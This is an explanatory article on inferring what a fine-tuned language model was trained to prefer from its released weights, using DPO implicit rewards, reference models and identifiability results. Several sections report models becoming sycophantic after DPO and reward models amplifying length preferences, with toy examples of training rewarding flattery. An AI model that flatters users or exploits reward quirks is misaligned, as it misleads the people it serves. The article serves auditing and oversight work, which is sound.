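# Auditing what a fine-tuned model was trained to prefer from its released weights

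## How preference fine-tuning changes a model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training that makes answers raters scored highly more likely and answers they scored poorly less likely. Many developers publish the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, but keep the ratings private. An outsider who wants to know what the raters preferred therefore has to infer it from the weights. The weights are often the best evidence an outsider can get for checking a developer's public claims about what a model favours or avoids, such as a claim that it treats political parties evenly.

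### From next tokens to answers

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the model continues "The color of the sky" by adding "is", computing new probabilities, and then adding "blue". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute how likely the model is to give a particular answer to a prompt, even one it would almost never give.

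Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and it may respond to a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts. Preference fine-tuning comes next and requires only judgements that one answer is better than another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later stages, describes a pipeline that then adds a round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the same sequence for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

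According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers seldom run the sequence just once, and they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models as they go. The released weights combine the effects of all these rounds, so a trait that an auditor finds in them may come from a rater, a demonstration, or a program that marks maths answers.

### From pairs to scores

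Suppose a developer tells its raters to choose accurate answers, but they tend to choose longer ones. They compare two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The short answer correctly explains the scattering of sunlight in two sentences. The long answer takes five paragraphs and wrongly attributes part of the colour to reflection from the sea. Of 100 raters, 73 choose the long answer.

Each judgement is recorded as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, without the reason for the preference. A long answer may have won because of its length, layout or tone, or because nobody spotted a mistake in it. The preferences don't have to come from people. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, without judging the individual answers. For others, they used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

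To turn such records into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the two scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The sky raters' choices therefore imply a gap of about 1 in favour of the long answer. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction.

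The formula makes the strong assumption that raters share one scale and disagree only because of noise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which they considered high.

A reward model extends the scores to answers that nobody has rated. It is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The developer trains it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. In a separate test, their reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters whose judgements the models had not been trained on.

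### Reinforcement learning and DPO

With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the language model write answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. So the developer adds a penalty for leaving the reference model, the model as it stood just before this stage. Write p for the fine-tuned model's probability of an answer and q for the reference model's. Training then maximises the average of

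r(answer) − β · log(p(answer) / q(answer))

The logarithm is called the log-ratio, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training maximised this objective perfectly, every answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

In the sky example, the same raters can produce a model that favors either answer, depending on β. Suppose the reference model was 20 times as likely to give the short answer as the long one. With β at 0.5, a score gap of 1 in favor of the long answer multiplies its relative odds by e², or about 7.4, so the short answer is still 2.7 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the long answer becomes roughly 1,100 times as likely as the short one.

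Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Under perfect training the score gap between two answers equals β times the difference in their log-ratios, so the language model can stand in for its own reward model (β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts that quantity straight into the reward-model loss:

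loss = −log σ( β · log(p(preferred) / q(preferred)) − β · log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

At the start p equals q, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps on pairs where the log-ratios still rank the rejected answer higher. In the sky example with β at 0.5, the updates balance once the log-ratios differ by about 2, because σ(0.5 × 2) is 73%, the same as the raters' split. Reinforcement learning with the penalty has the same end point, but DPO takes less computation to reach it because, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the model generates no fresh answers during training. A developer who used DPO may therefore have no reward model to disclose to an auditor.

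### What a weight release contains

A typical release consists of the final weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layout, and the tokenizer. These are enough to run the model and compute the probability of any answer. The release usually leaves out the preference data, the instructions to raters, any reward model, the value of β and the reference model. Without the reference model, nobody can compute q, so nobody can compute a log-ratio.

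Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight releases, which provide the final model, from fully open ones, which also provide the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each training stage. Olmo 3 is fully open. They compare it with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model for which not even the base model is public.

### Four meanings of "trained to prefer"

A model "prefers" one answer to another only in the sense that it gives the first a higher probability. People who argue about a model's values often mean different things by "trained to prefer". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). An audit of preference fine-tuning must also distinguish behaviour produced by this stage from behaviour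 left over from earlier ones.

| Meaning | In the sky example, with β at 0.5 | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer intended | The accurate answer | Policy documents, instructions to raters |
| What the preference data or reward model rewarded | The long answer, by 73 raters to 27 | The preference data, the reward model |
| What training changed | The long answer gained about sevenfold on the short one; suppose the model also began to agree more with its users | The finished model against the reference model |
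| What the finished model now favours | Of these two answers, still the short one, 2.7 to 1 | The finished model alone |

All four rows differ, and each of the gaps turns up in real training.

The reward can differ from what the developer intended, because guidelines don't fully determine how raters judge answers. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset, were told to rank factually correct answers above incorrect ones and to search the internet when unsure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had annotators mark errors in answers and estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less.

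Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested something close to the sky example. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in versions of about 50 and 100 words, some with deliberate errors, and converted people's choices between answers into Elo ratings, the scale chess players use. Crowd workers' choices gave long answers with several major factual errors a rating of 1025 and short correct answers 970, a gap at which the long, wrong answer would be expected to win about 58% of comparisons. Accuracy still mattered to the crowd, since long correct answers rated highest at 1091, but length outweighed it. Expert annotators reversed the order, with 1029 for the short correct answers and 892 for the long wrong ones, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

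A developer can also knowingly train a model on different priorities from those it uses to evaluate the model. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

The second row of the table doesn't show that a reward model can exaggerate a preference in its training data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that human raters for WebGPT, a question-answering project, preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet in the reward model trained on those preferences, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72. When they used that reward model to train a language model, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. An auditor who finds a strong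 preference for length in a model like this has found the reward model's exaggeration of the raters' slight preference.

In theory, what training rewards and what it changes should match, because perfect training makes the log-ratios mirror the scores, but in practice they can differ. Olmo 3's preference pairs were not about flattery, yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, going along with a user's view to please them, more than doubled after the DPO stage. It stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. A preference for longer answers can arise in a similar way. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models whose preference data was nearly balanced for length. When they ranked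 fresh answers by implicit reward, the top answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom one. Comparing the best and worst of several answers exaggerates any difference, but that probably doesn't explain the whole figure.

Correcting the reward does not reliably close the gap either. The sky developer could subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Runs without the penalty showed neither problem, so the penalty was the cause. Ettinger and colleagues changed the data instead, capping the length difference between preferred and rejected answers in their chat pairs at 100 tokens.

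A finished model may not favour the answers that preference training pushed it towards. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that, on most common preference datasets, tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one less than 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. DPO moved probabilities in the right direction but seldom far enough to reverse the reference model's original ranking, as with the sky answers at β = 0.5. An auditor who looks only at which answers the finished model favours will therefore mostly be measuring the effects of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

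Length complicates this measurement too. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so any particular long answer is improbable. On one dataset, the same tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, and 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. A model can give the short sky answer a higher probability than any single long answer and still write long answers most of the time, because there are so many more of them. An auditor has to sample a finished model's answers and measure their length to find out whether it favours long ones.

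## What the released weights can and cannot determine

To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, an auditor compares the finished model with the reference model and works out what reward would have produced the change. If training followed the penalised objective exactly, a few lines of algebra recover this reward, except for some features that no amount of computation can determine. Real training follows the objective only loosely, which introduces errors.

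### Deriving the implicit reward

Take a single prompt and every answer the model could give to it. As before, q is the reference model's probability for an answer, p is the fine-tuned model's, and r is the reward. The developer wants the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p · (r − β · log(p / q))

where Σ means adding up over all the answers. Because r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), the same sum can take the form

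−β · Σ p · log( p / (q · exp(r/β)) )

The quantities q · exp(r/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their total, and divide each of them by it:

p* = q · exp(r/β) / Z

In terms of p*, the objective is

β · log Z − β · Σ p · log(p / p*)

The term β · log Z does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when p and p* are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at p = p*.

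Earlier researchers had already derived this solution. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β · log(p / q) + β · log Z

An auditor with both models can compute log(p / q) for any answer. The auditor cannot compute Z, because that requires the rewards the auditor is looking for. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's reward from another's.

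### A worked example

Suppose people ask an assistant whether their business plan is any good, and it has only three possible answers: a blunt one, a balanced one and a flattering one. The raters like flattery, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the formula gives:

| Answer | Reference probability q | Reward r | q · exp(r/β) | Fine-tuned probability p | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
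| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Balanced | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Z is the total of the fourth column, about 2.79. The log-ratios rise by 1 from blunt to balanced and by 1 again from balanced to flattering, as the rewards do. A single log-ratio is much less informative about the reward than these differences are. The balanced answer has a positive reward but a slightly negative log-ratio, because the flattering answer took up so much of the probability.

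Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 and β to 2 leaves r/β unchanged. The formula uses only that ratio, so training produces exactly the same model, and nobody could use the weights to tell the two training runs apart.

Using the wrong reference model causes more serious errors. Suppose the auditor can't get the right one and substitutes a related model that already favoured flattery, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The log-ratios become −0.111, −0.027 and 0.056. The gap between the flattering and blunt answers shrinks from 2 to about 0.17, so the auditor concludes that training hardly rewarded flattery. If the substitute's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the blunt answer scores 0.71 higher than the flattering one, and the auditor wrongly concludes that training rewarded bluntness over flattery.

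In general, an auditor who uses a substitute for the true reference model recovers the true reward plus β · log(true reference / substitute reference), up to the usual constant. The error is as large as the difference between the two reference models, which can easily exceed the effect of preference fine-tuning. Finding the right reference is a large part of the practical work of an audit.

### What stays unknown with the right reference

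Suppose people also ask the assistant about their poems. The reference probabilities are the same as for business plans, but the rewards are 10, 11 and 12. The extra ten points multiply every term by exp(10), and Z grows by the same factor, so the fine-tuned probabilities are identical to those for business plans. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They proved that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences between answers and the same optimal model. The auditor also cannot recover the missing amount by calculating Z from the two models, because adding up q · (p / q) over all the answers gives 1 for any pair of models, whatever the original Z was.

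An auditor therefore can't compare the log-ratios of answers to different prompts. If refusing to help with a burglary has a log-ratio of 3 and a balanced answer about immigration has a log-ratio of 1, that doesn't show that training put more weight on refusing. But an auditor can compare the gap between two answers to one prompt with the gap between two answers to another. If a left-leaning answer's log-ratio is 2 higher than a right-leaning one's on a question about tax, and only 0.5 higher on a question about immigration, then training favored the left-leaning answer more strongly on tax, provided β was the same for both.

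If the developer has not published β, the size of the reward gaps is also unknown, so the auditor can tell which answer the raters preferred but not by how large a majority. The balanced answer's log-ratio is 1 higher than the blunt answer's. At β = 1, the reward gap is 1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula 73% of raters would prefer the balanced answer. That share would be 52% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 5.

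A third unknown is how the reward was divided among an answer's tokens. A reward model usually scores the complete answer, but a developer could also pay out reward bit by bit as the text appears. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived a version of the formula for single tokens:

β · log(p(token) / q(token)) = reward for the token + V(after the token) − V(before it)

V is the value of an unfinished text, roughly the reward still to come. Moving some reward from a late token to an early one lowers V between the two tokens by the same amount, so the left-hand side doesn't change. Researchers call such rearrangements potential shaping.

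Suppose half of the reference model's answers open with the word "Great", and the raters give one extra point to answers that do. With β at 1, the fine-tuned model opens with "Great" 73% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.38 for that word, −0.62 for any other opening, and zero for everything afterwards. These numbers are the same whether the developer assigns the point to the word itself or to the end of the answer. A high log-ratio on a token marks where the expected reward went up, which may be well before the token that receives the reward. *From r to Q* shows that DPO can represent any division of the reward among tokens, and *RED* (2024) comes to the same conclusion.

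This doesn't matter for a complete answer, because the values V cancel when the auditor sums over its tokens. They no longer cancel when the model works as an agent. After it sends a search query, the next text depends on what the web returns, and V may rise or fall by chance. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that in such settings no formula using only the two models' probabilities gives the exact reward for a run. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows, in closely related mathematics, that the remaining random error averages to zero. It therefore distorts the score of a single run more than an average over many.

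### The identifiability theorems

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to be pursuing it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied how much any method could recover under ideal conditions. They assumed that the observer knows the agent's exact probability of taking each action in each situation, and that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which plays the same role as the penalty in preference fine-tuning. They proved that for any assignment of values to situations, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. The behaviour is therefore consistent with as many reward functions as there are ways to assign the values.

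They also explain this by counting. The business-plan example has three unknown rewards. The observer knows three probabilities, but only two are independent because they must add up to 1. This leaves one number undetermined, which is the prompt's constant. At the level of tokens, every unfinished answer has its own undetermined number, so the auditor can't tell how the reward was divided among the tokens.

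Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine a reward up to a single constant by watching agents pursue it in two sufficiently different environments, or by watching agents that discount future reward at two different rates. A weight release provides neither kind of evidence, because it contains only one model, and in ordinary chat the environment only adds each chosen token to the text.

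*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) compares what different kinds of evidence leave open about the reward. It proves that the behaviour of an agent like the one above determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, which applies where the environment is random, is shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Comparisons between complete sequences of actions, the counterpart of raters choosing between finished answers, still leave potential shaping open. So even unlimited ratings of the original kind wouldn't reveal which token earned the reward. The raters' choices would reveal this if they could also compare fragments of any length.

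Another of their theorems covers an observer who infers a reward in one environment and applies it in a second, where some actions have different consequences. For any values one might choose for those actions, some reward assigns them those values and fits the original evidence equally well. This is a worst-case result, because the proof depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after the action. Still, a reward that an auditor infers from chat answers is not guaranteed to apply to the same model when it browses the web or runs code.

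Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate rewards give the same answer to the question at hand. This is true of whether training favoured the flattering answer to a prompt over the blunt one, but usually not of whether it rewarded honesty more than safety, because that requires comparing answers across prompts.

### An implicit reward is no evidence of preference training

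The formula r = β · log(p / q) + β · log Z applies regardless of how the developer got from q to p. It requires only matching support, meaning that the two models give a positive probability to the same answers. Models with the same vocabulary almost always meet this condition, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

Suppose the developer of the business-plan assistant had collected no preferences and had instead written 1,000 demonstrations (179 blunt, 292 balanced and 529 flattering) and trained the model to imitate them. This would produce the same model as before, with the same log-ratios, so an auditor would find a reward of 2 for flattery even though the training used no rewards.

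*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to assign implicit rewards to models trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as those trained with DPO. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a formal version of it, showing that fitting a model to demonstrations in the usual way is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with rewards of the form β · log p. That expression has no reference model, which amounts to assuming that every answer was equally likely beforehand. For the business-plan assistant, the expression gives gaps of 0.49 and 0.59 instead of 1 and 1.

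*From r to Q* contains the most general statement, that every language model is optimal for some reward. This includes a model whose weights have been scrambled with random noise. The statement "This model's implicit reward favours flattery" therefore describes how two models differ. To attribute that difference to preference training, an auditor needs to know from another source that preference training produced it.

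### How real training departs from the formula

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity from misspecification, which is a wrong assumption about how the reward led to the behaviour. They mainly consider inferring what people want, and doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how human preferences turn into actions. An auditor of language models has an easier task, because training code is much simpler than a human mind. But the derivation assumes that training reached the optimum of one particular objective, and developers don't aim for that. The published training recipe for Olmo 3 shows how far training can depart from this assumption.

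**Training stops early.** Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO for one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, depending on the model. They chose the learning rate and the number of pairs based on benchmark results, which improved up to a point and then got worse. The size of the log-ratios in the finished model therefore depends partly on when its benchmark scores peaked. In the sky example with β at 0.5, if the developer stopped training when the log-ratios differed by 0.6 instead of 2, an auditor would infer that 57% of raters preferred the long answer, not 73%.

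When one model's answers are always preferred over another's, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only stopping training limits the gap. This applies to Olmo 3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, because the larger of two models supplied every preferred answer and the smaller one every rejected answer. Skalse and colleagues describe the same effect in theory. Choices with Bradley-Terry noise show how large the reward gaps are, because raters pick the worse option more often when the two are close in reward, while perfectly consistent choices show only the order of the options.

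**The loss constrains only the pairs in the data.** Suppose the raters of business-plan answers compared blunt answers with balanced ones and never saw a flattering one. The DPO loss then depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the blunt and balanced answers, and is lowest when that gap is 1. A model with probabilities of 0.376, 0.614 and 0.010 meets that condition, and so does one with 0.038, 0.062 and 0.900, where the last number is the probability of the flattering answer. An auditor would infer from the first model that flattery scores 3.7 below a balanced answer, and from the second that it scores 3.1 above. How the network generalises from the pairs it saw determines which model the developer gets.

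A real network also can't adjust every answer's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model initially gives each answer a probability of one third and has a single adjustable parameter. Raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. Almost all of the comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins. Training can only make A more likely than C by raising the parameter, which leaves B, the best answer, less likely than it was at the start. An auditor would infer that A's reward is about 2 higher than B's, when it is actually 1 lower.

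The model in this example gets the ranking wrong even though the data is unlimited and the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. If the raters had compared all three pairs equally often, the same model would have put B first, though it would then have ranked C above A. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. A network with billions of weights can express far more than their toy model, so such outright reversals are probably less common in practice. But it still has many fewer weights than possible answers, and an auditor who doesn't have the preference data can't know which pairs were compared most often.

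**The loss may not be the standard one.** Ettinger and colleagues used a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, L:

loss = −log σ( (β / L(preferred)) · log(p(preferred) / q(preferred)) − (β / L(rejected)) · log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

They set β to 5. Because they divide by answer length, this is equivalent to a standard β of 0.05 for two answers of 100 tokens each, and 0.005 for two answers of 1,000 tokens. Both are lower than the values of 0.1 and 0.5 in the sky example. An auditor who put β = 5 into the standard formula would overstate the reward gap between the 100-token answers by a factor of 100.

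Using the wrong formula can also reverse which of two answers gets the higher reward. Say a 400-token answer has a total log-ratio of 20 and a 100-token answer has one of 10. The standard formula gives the long answer the higher reward. Per token, though, the long answer's log-ratio is 0.05 and the short one's is 0.1, so the short answer gets the higher reward under the length-normalised loss that Olmo 3's developers used. A developer therefore has to disclose which version of DPO it used, since people use the name for both. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, describes DPO experiments that use the total log-ratio as the standard setting, but the length-normalised loss with β at 5 for an earlier Olmo model.

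The log-ratio between a finished model and its base model is the sum of the log-ratios for each training stage. An auditor can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 because the checkpoints are public. With only the base and finished models, an auditor can compute only the total, which mixes effects such as a preference for polite answers and a reward for correct maths in unknown proportions.

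The derivation doesn't apply to the reinforcement learning stage. Ettinger and colleagues, like many developers now, left out the penalty for moving away from the reference model because it restricted the updates and they found that training stayed stable without it. The penalty makes the model's probabilities depend on the sizes of the rewards. Without it, the ideal business-plan assistant would give the flattering answer every time, whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 50. In practice, training stops long before the model reaches that extreme, so the log-ratios depend on how long training ran.

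Olmo 3 provides an example. The developers released a 32-billion-parameter thinking model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run with the same prompts and scoring to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The later model scored higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (68.1, up from 47.6), but lower on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat (69.1, down from 74.2). An auditor who computed implicit rewards for the two models would get different answers, even though both were trained on the same reward.

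Some rewards leave no trace in the weights. At each step of this stage, the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the training code subtracts their average score from each one's score. If all eight score the same, the model can't learn anything from them, so the code drops the prompt. Suppose a developer used this method with a heavy penalty for insulting the user, on a model whose sampled answers never insulted anyone. The penalty would never change a score, so the weights would come out exactly as they would have without it. An auditor could confirm that the model doesn't insult people, but couldn't tell from the weights whether the developer had penalized insults.

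## Computing the implicit reward and checking it on new answers

An auditor who has the fine-tuned model and a reference model can compute implicit rewards with very little code. For each candidate answer to a prompt, the auditor computes the log-probability under both models and subtracts the reference model's value from the fine-tuned model's. Of two answers, training favoured the one with the larger difference. Most of the effort goes into finding the right reference model, choosing which answers to compare, and checking whether the ranking holds for answers unlike those in the training data.

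### Choosing the reference

The auditor starts by tracing the model's lineage, which is the series of checkpoints from the pretrained base to the release. Developers usually name the base model but are less careful about the steps in between. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models that also scores DPO models by their implicit rewards, notes that some DPO releases don't clearly document which reference model the developers used. Each possible reference measures something different:

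| Reference | What the log-ratio measures |
|---|---|
| Pretrained base | All training after pretraining: demonstrations, preferences and checkable tasks |
| Supervised checkpoint | Preference fine-tuning and everything after it |
| Checkpoint just before one stage | That stage alone |
| A related model from outside the lineage | The training, plus every other difference between the two models |
| None | How likely the finished model is to give the answer, for whatever reason |

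To test a claim about preference fine-tuning, the auditor needs the checkpoint from just before that stage. The pretrained base is suited to broader questions, such as whether a company made another firm's base model more partisan, because the company is responsible for everything it did to the model after that point. Using a related model from outside the lineage as the reference is risky because it can reverse the result, as happened in the flattery example.

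When no reference model is available, researchers sometimes set its probability to 1 for every answer, a convention that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. The "reward" is then just the finished model's log-probability. *RM-Bench* (2024) measured how this affects accuracy, using DPO models trained on four different preference datasets. Their implicit rewards picked the better answer in 57.5% to 62.1% of cases with the reference model, Tülu 2 13B, and in 44.6% to 54.4% without it, which is about what guessing would achieve.

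### Scoring matched answers

The two answers should differ only in the feature the auditor wants to test. If a left-leaning answer about tax is also longer, politer and better organised than the right-leaning one, any of these differences could explain its higher log-ratio.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, show how to construct such a comparison. They wanted to know whether training favours matching some users' English over others'. In one request, written in African American English, a user mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me" to the movies. One reply matches the user's grammar ("who keep dragging you") and another with the same content uses standard grammar ("who keeps dragging you"). They scored both replies under consecutive checkpoints, then scored the same two replies to a standard American English version of the request. With s for an answer's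 log-ratio divided by its number of tokens, they calculated

matching bonus = [s(matched) − s(standard)] for the dialect request − [s(matched) − s(standard)] for the standard request

Suppose training lowers the dialect reply's score relative to the standard reply's by 0.05 when the user writes in dialect, and by 0.03 when the user doesn't. The bonus is the first gap minus the second, or −0.05 − (−0.03) = −0.02. Subtracting the second gap removes any general shift away from dialect and leaves the part that depends on whether the user writes in dialect. The gaps can be compared across prompts because each prompt's constant cancels within its own gap.

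They applied this to ten model lineages with public checkpoints for every stage after pretraining, including Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. On average, the DPO stage's bonus for matching British and Australian spelling was 0.020 per token higher than its bonus for matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Over a 100-token reply, this difference adds up to 2, which changes the relative odds by a factor of about seven. Sampling replies would not have revealed it, because after fine-tuning the models answered almost everyone in standard English, and even British spelling became rarer.

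The evidence for this finding is weaker than the average suggests. Kou and colleagues' preregistered statistical model gave a clear result for only two of the ten lineages, and they chose the stronger test later. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so training may have responded to the type of feature rather than its social standing. The researchers call their measure an "update diagnostic" and don't claim to have identified the reward.

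**Length and initial probability.** Length hardly matters when two replies differ by a few letters. For other pairs, the auditor should use whichever form of the log-ratio the developer trained with, total or per token, and report both if that is unknown. An answer's probability before training can also distort the comparison. In Olmo 2 32B, the DPO stage raised the probability of unlikely replies far more than it did in the other models, and dialect replies are unlikely to begin with. In the raw figures, the stage therefore favoured African American English and Singlish by 0.031 per token. After Kou and colleagues adjusted for length and initial probability, it favoured British and Australian spelling by 0.012. The raw figure describes how training changed these replies, while the adjusted one compares them with others that were equally likely before training. Kou and colleagues recommend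 reporting both figures.

**Tokenizers and formatting.** Checkpoints in one lineage normally share a tokenizer. If two models split text differently, an auditor can compare single tokens only where both vocabularies contain them. The auditor can still compare whole answers, but should divide by the number of characters because the token counts will differ. Both models should receive the prompt in the same format. Chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation, and a base model may never have seen them, so part of the log-ratio between the two models can reflect the chat model's familiarity with the format.

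The auditor then ranks the answers to each prompt by log-ratio, ignoring whether the log-ratio is positive. In a DPO run that *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracked over 14 checkpoints, the implicit reward on ordinary records fell to −0.86 for preferred answers and to −1.57 for rejected ones. An auditor who looked only at the preferred answers would have concluded that training discouraged them.

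### Chains with and without the middle checkpoints

The Olmo and Tülu chains are the easy case, because an auditor can measure each stage separately. They also show how misleading the hard case can be, in which the developer has published only the base model and the finished one. Log-ratios add up across stages, so for some of their lineages the figures from Kou and colleagues show how much of the total came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from DPO. The table gives the raw advantage of British and Australian spelling, in hundredths per token:

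| Model | Supervised stage | DPO stage | Supervised stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3.2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2.6 | 3.0 | 46% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 8% |

For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, the only possible comparison was between the base and finished models, which showed a raw advantage of 1.9 for British spelling. Preference fine-tuning could account for nearly all of that, as in Zephyr, or for very little, as in the smallest Olmo. The auditor can say that training after pretraining favoured British spelling, but can't attribute this to preference fine-tuning. If the developer has also withheld the base model, as with Qwen 3 32B, even the broader claim requires another model to stand in for the base.

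### Tokens that neither model would say

An auditor who chooses the answers by hand can test only for preferences they have already thought of. For one-word answers, the auditor can instead score every token in the vocabulary. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

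They found that the raw log-ratio works badly for such a search. If a code fragment's probability rises from 10⁻¹³ under the reference model to 10⁻⁹ under the fine-tuned one, its log-ratio is 9.2. If the probability of the word "Freedom" rises from 10% to 40%, which any user would notice, its log-ratio is only 1.4. A vocabulary contains many tokens that neither model would ever produce as an answer, and their tiny probabilities vary enough between the models to fill both ends of the ranking.

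Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities:

mixture-weighted score = ½ · (p + q) · log(p / q)

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the code fragment about 0.000000005.

The weighting also hides cases where training made a rare answer even rarer. If training cuts the probability of replying "Idiot" from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the log-ratio is −9.2 but the weighted score is only −0.0005. The weighted score shows which changes a user would notice, which aren't always the ones that training rewarded or penalised most. An auditor looking for suppressed answers should name the candidates in advance and compare their raw log-ratios.

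Another remedy, from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), has a similar limitation. It drops any token whose probability under the finished model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This removes junk tokens, but it also removes every token that training has made very unlikely.

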